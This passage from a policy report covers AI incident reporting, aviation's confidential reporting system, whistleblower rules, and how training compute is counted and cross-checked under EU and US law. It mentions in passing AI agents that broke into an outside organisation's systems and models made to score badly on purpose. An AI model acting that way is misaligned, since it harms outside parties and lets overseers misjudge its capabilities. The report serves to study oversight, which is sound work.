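Hospitals provide evidence of this effect. In the 1990s the management researcher Amy Edmondson expected hospital units with better teamwork to make fewer medication errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. Their staff seemed more willing to admit mistakes and discuss them. OpenAI's figure could be high for a similar reason, because the company has rechecked millions of past runs with better detection methods since July. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 80 came from that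 search.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The July events could count as one incident, as one for each outside organisation whose systems or accounts the agents used, or as 700. A total would mean more if developers also reported how many hours their agents had worked, what share of the work they monitored, and how often their monitoring caught test incidents that staff had planted.

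### Aviation's answer

American aviation has a system for reporting events that people would rather not admit. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

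The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 and has received more than two million reports. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report hazards and mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA runs the system because pilots did not trust the aviation regulator with their admissions. Its staff remove the names, analyse each report, and alert the regulator and airlines to serious hazards. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

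Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System are good evidence that people will report their own mistakes to a neutral body that protects them. The reports reveal new kinds of hazard and give a minimum number of events. NASA warns, however, that they cannot show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. They also cannot show how many accidents the system has prevented, since flying became safer for many other reasons. Aviation accident rates come from compulsory accident reports and the number of flights.

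Under similar rules, the July break-in would probably get no protection because it harmed an outsider. The message board incident in May is the kind of near miss such a system is meant to collect. Arnold and Llerena likewise propose reporting a wider range of events with less paperwork, and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that nobody suffers for uncovering a problem.

Copying the system would be difficult, however. Hundreds of thousands of people fly or maintain aircraft in America, so removing a name usually hides the reporter. But anyone in the industry could identify a frontier developer from a description of its agents. American state laws also give developers no equivalent of NASA to report to. New York's office must consider passing incident reports to the state attorney general, so a report kept from journalists could still reach prosecutors.

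Individual staff could still be a valuable source, since OpenAI employees had seen the message board weeks before the attack. SB 53 forbids retaliation against workers who report catastrophic risks and requires employers to tell them their rights, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. But late amendments narrowed the protected group to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Winshell's (2025) *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer on another team who saw the message board might not qualify. New York dropped whistleblower protections from its final act, according to MultiState, while the EU's general whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act.

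### Incident reporting and the design features

Measured against the features that improved aid and mining data, incident reporting is at an early stage:

| Feature | AI incident reporting in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Narrow, countable fields | Two of the states' four fields (the date and internal use) are countable, and none gives the severity |
| Machine-readable format | The OECD template could supply one, but the state laws do not require it |
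| Publication from working systems | Feasible, since developers already log security alerts |
| A second record | Sometimes exists in a victim's logs, but no regime requires a comparison |
| Outside scoring with feedback | Not possible while the reports are confidential |
| Legal condition | Fines exist, but few events meet the states' definition |
| Money for users | Officials are the main readers, and may lack the expertise |
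| Stable funding for the checker | New York will charge large developers for its office |

The easiest improvement would probably be to lower the reporting threshold and keep the form short. OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53. More reports would also make feedback possible. Aid donors corrected their files when someone pointed out errors, but a state office can give little feedback if it receives hardly any reports.

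A second record is harder to arrange. Hugging Face's logs confirmed OpenAI's findings within a day, much as treasury receipts confirm a mining company's payments. A regulator could ask every outside victim for its own account. But when agents misbehave entirely inside a company, as on the message board in May, only the company has the logs. METR read some of them because OpenAI invited it, and California's attorney general is still trying to get the remaining details in court.

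## Reporting the computing power used to train AI

Training compute is easier for outsiders to check than an AI agent's behaviour because it is a quantity, like a royalty payment, and other organisations keep related records. Chip makers know how many chips they sold, cloud providers bill customers by the hour, and power companies meter data centres. Outsiders can track some of this without anyone's permission. For example, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Our latest work* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026.

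The payer and the recipient of a royalty both record it in dollars, but nobody sells or meters the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The cloud provider records hours and the power company records kilowatt-hours. The developer has to calculate the number of operations, and the result depends on which counting rules it uses.

### The reporting rules

President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to disclose the location of any computing cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. American cloud providers also had to identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research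 centre. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the developers' and cluster owners' reports quarterly. It never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission says it expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run starts, since they book chips long in advance. They must report the total to two significant figures and describe how they calculated it. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but its duties continue while the Commission decides.

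The Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and test models since 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations only to decide which developers their laws cover. Neither state requires developers to report the number of operations they used, so a developer that calculates 9 × 10²⁵ does not have to show anyone the calculation. According to Mayer Brown (2025), California's law applies as soon as a developer has begun training a model above the threshold, whether or not it releases the model.

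The EU rules are less clear about unreleased models. They apply once a company places a model on the European market, but the Commission's guidelines also include models used internally for work essential to a product or service sold to others. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is exempt.

### What outsiders can estimate

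Few developers publish their training compute, and computing power was one of the weakest areas in Stanford's 2025 index. Some older disclosures were much fuller. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3.1 gave the number of chips, the model's size and the amount of training data, which is enough to calculate that the largest version took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to estimate compute when a developer does not report it:

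- **Hardware.** Multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and utilisation, which is the share of top speed that the chips actually reach. In large training runs it is typically 30–50%.
- **Operations.** For most language models, multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) by the number of training tokens, and then by six. Epoch prefers this method when it has the data because it does not need a guess about utilisation.
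- **Test scores.** Fit a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, and use it to find the compute that would produce the unknown model's scores.

Epoch rates its confidence in each model's entry in its database. The ratings correspond to these 90% ranges, which the last column applies to an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ operations:

| Rating | Typical basis | Error either way | Range for 5 × 10²⁵ |
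|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Published compute, or nearly all the inputs | 3 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | An important detail is missing | 10 times | 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | Plausible guesses about chips and time | 31 times | 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

Even Epoch's best rating is not enough to establish whether this model passed 10²⁶. The rating reflects the least certain of three figures (compute, parameters and data), so the compute estimate may be more reliable than the rating suggests. But Epoch based its compute figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 on second-hand reports about the chips and training time, and it uses estimates of this kind as an example of what receives its lowest rating.

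The same problem affects the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ operations, above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. Epoch found at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Outside estimates can show how fast the industry is growing, but a regulator could not rely on them to enforce a threshold.

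### One training run, several totals

The developer has better data, but its answer also depends on how it counts. Suppose it trains a model for 90 days on 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At full speed the total would be:

30,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips. At 35% utilisation, the run performs 8.1 × 10²⁵ operations, below the American threshold of 10²⁶. It would pass that threshold at about 43% utilisation, well within the typical range.

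| How the developer counts | Total | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 35% utilisation | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 35% utilisation, plus later training that makes up 20% of the total | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | Just |
| 35% utilisation, with 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The third row assumes that the 90 days cover only pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then refine it with methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 20% of the R1 model's compute for this later stage.

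In the last row, the chips use shorter, less precise numbers and work about twice as fast. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer can roughly double its reported total without using more chips or time.

The laws settle some of these questions:

| | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Actual, using utilisation | Counts operations, but gives no method |
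| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Synthetic data (text that a model generates for training) | Counted unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Abandoned experiments | Not counted if they only taught the staff something | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model whose skills the new one copies | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model to grade answers | Not counted | Not mentioned |
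| Permitted error | 30% | None stated |

California's row on later training comes from Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law lists only the original run and later modifications, so a developer could reasonably leave out the computing power used for abandoned runs and synthetic data. The revoked American order also set its threshold without settling whether to count these.

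The European Commission (2025) goes into much more detail. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. But if it publishes the same data, it can leave out that compute, because nobody can reliably tell public synthetic text from other public text. The exemption is practical, but it lets a developer lower its reported total by publishing a dataset.

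The rule on distillation, which means training a model to copy a larger one, leaves a bigger gap. A company could train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, keep it for research, and use it to teach a small model that takes only 5 × 10²⁴. The Commission would not presume that the small model poses systemic risk, although it could still designate the model as posing one. California's law would cover the company because it trained the large model.

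The EU's 30% margin also matters near a threshold, because a developer that reports 8.1 × 10²⁵ may have used as much as 1.05 × 10²⁶. The margin is reasonable for an estimate made before training starts, but the developer should know the total much more precisely once training ends.

A single total also hides how a developer calculated it, much as merging projects does in American oil and gas reports. If developers reported separate figures for pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, a regulator could apply one counting rule to every company and recalculate old totals if the rule changed.

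### Comparing the developer's record with the provider's

None of these laws requires anyone to compare a developer's figure with another organisation's record. An EITI-style comparison could start with chip-hours, because both the developer and its cloud provider record them. An independent administrator would ask each for its figure without showing it the other's, as the administrators did in Liberia.

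The training run above used 30,000 chips for 2,160 hours, or 64.8 million chip-hours. Suppose the cloud provider billed the developer for 72 million over the same period. The administrator would ask for records that explain the difference:

| | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Provider's bill | 72.0 |
| Testing finished models | −3.5 |
| Abandoned experiments | −2.7 |
| Unexplained | −1.0 |
| Developer's training record | 64.8 |

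At 35% utilisation, the unexplained million chip-hours represent about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1.5% of the run. If the developer had left out another month of training on the same chips, the gap would have been 21.6 million chip-hours, enough to take the total to about 1.1 × 10²⁶, above the American threshold.

Electricity use is a rougher check. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. With Epoch's allowances for other server equipment and cooling, 30,000 H100s would need about 41 megawatts. A data centre that drew only 15 megawatts throughout the 90 days could not have run them at close to full power. A meter reading that matched would be weaker evidence, since the chips could have been doing something else.

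Utilisation is the hardest number to check because it does not appear on a provider's bill. The administrator could compare the total calculated from hardware use with the total calculated from the model's size and training data. Erben and colleagues say the two methods usually agree within a factor of two, and suggest treating a gap of more than ten times as evidence of a false report. The comparison would therefore reveal a large omission, but the administrator would need the company's own utilisation logs to determine whether a run reported at 8 × 10²⁵ operations had reached 10²⁶.

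A cloud provider's customer list could also reveal developers that had not reported at all, just as Liberia's treasury had receipts from companies that had not returned forms. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud providers identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering.

Four things stand in the way:

- **Own data centres.** Google and Meta train models on their own chips, so the developer and the provider are the same company. The power company and outside chip suppliers still have separate records, but these show what the company could have run and not what it did run.
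- **Customer secrecy.** Cloud providers promise confidentiality, and Erben and colleagues think it unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand their data. They suggest that developers could ask providers to release the records voluntarily. British oil companies do much the same when they waive tax secrecy for the EITI, though a developer with something to hide would refuse.
- **Several sites.** A developer can split its training between providers, and each would see only its own part. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would also need other governments' help.
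- **Foreign and custom chips.** The administrator needs a chip's top speed and power rating. Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes on computing clusters report that it could not find power ratings for some Chinese chips or for one of Google's.

The Commission is not currently pursuing the energy check. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed energy reporting among the tasks the Commission would set aside this year.

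### Does compute still indicate risk?

A precise compute figure is of little use if compute no longer shows which models are dangerous. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that refining a model after pre-training can add a lot of capability for little compute. A future model could therefore stay far below a threshold yet be more capable than the models the threshold was meant to catch. Tülu 405B, a refined version of Llama 3.1, is a small example. One refining step took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the original training compute, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Models can also give better answers by computing for longer when they respond, and training totals leave that out.

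Algorithms are improving, so a given level of capability takes less compute each year. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and capability was becoming less predictable and that the chosen compute thresholds had no clear scientific basis.

Erben and colleagues accept much of this but reply that compute is still the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Developers know it before training starts, whereas test scores come only afterwards, and a company can make a model score badly on purpose. Among 231 language models, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting text. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Jaime Sevilla, one of the study's four authors, runs Epoch AI, and much of the study's evidence comes from Epoch's data, so its findings are not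 independent of Epoch's.

The reply works for a threshold that triggers scrutiny, but it would not justify treating a model as safe because its compute was low. It also depends on the threshold keeping up with growth in compute. Erben and colleagues put that growth at four to five times a year for leading models, so a threshold set at the frontier would be ten times too low after about a year and a half. They recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. Raising the threshold would give the AI Office's small staff fewer models to examine, but some capable models would no longer receive automatic scrutiny.

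The higher threshold would not stay selective for long either, since Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2030. California's technology department may advise legislators on redefining which developers the state's law covers, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The European Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the Commission had still not committed to a change by April, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months.
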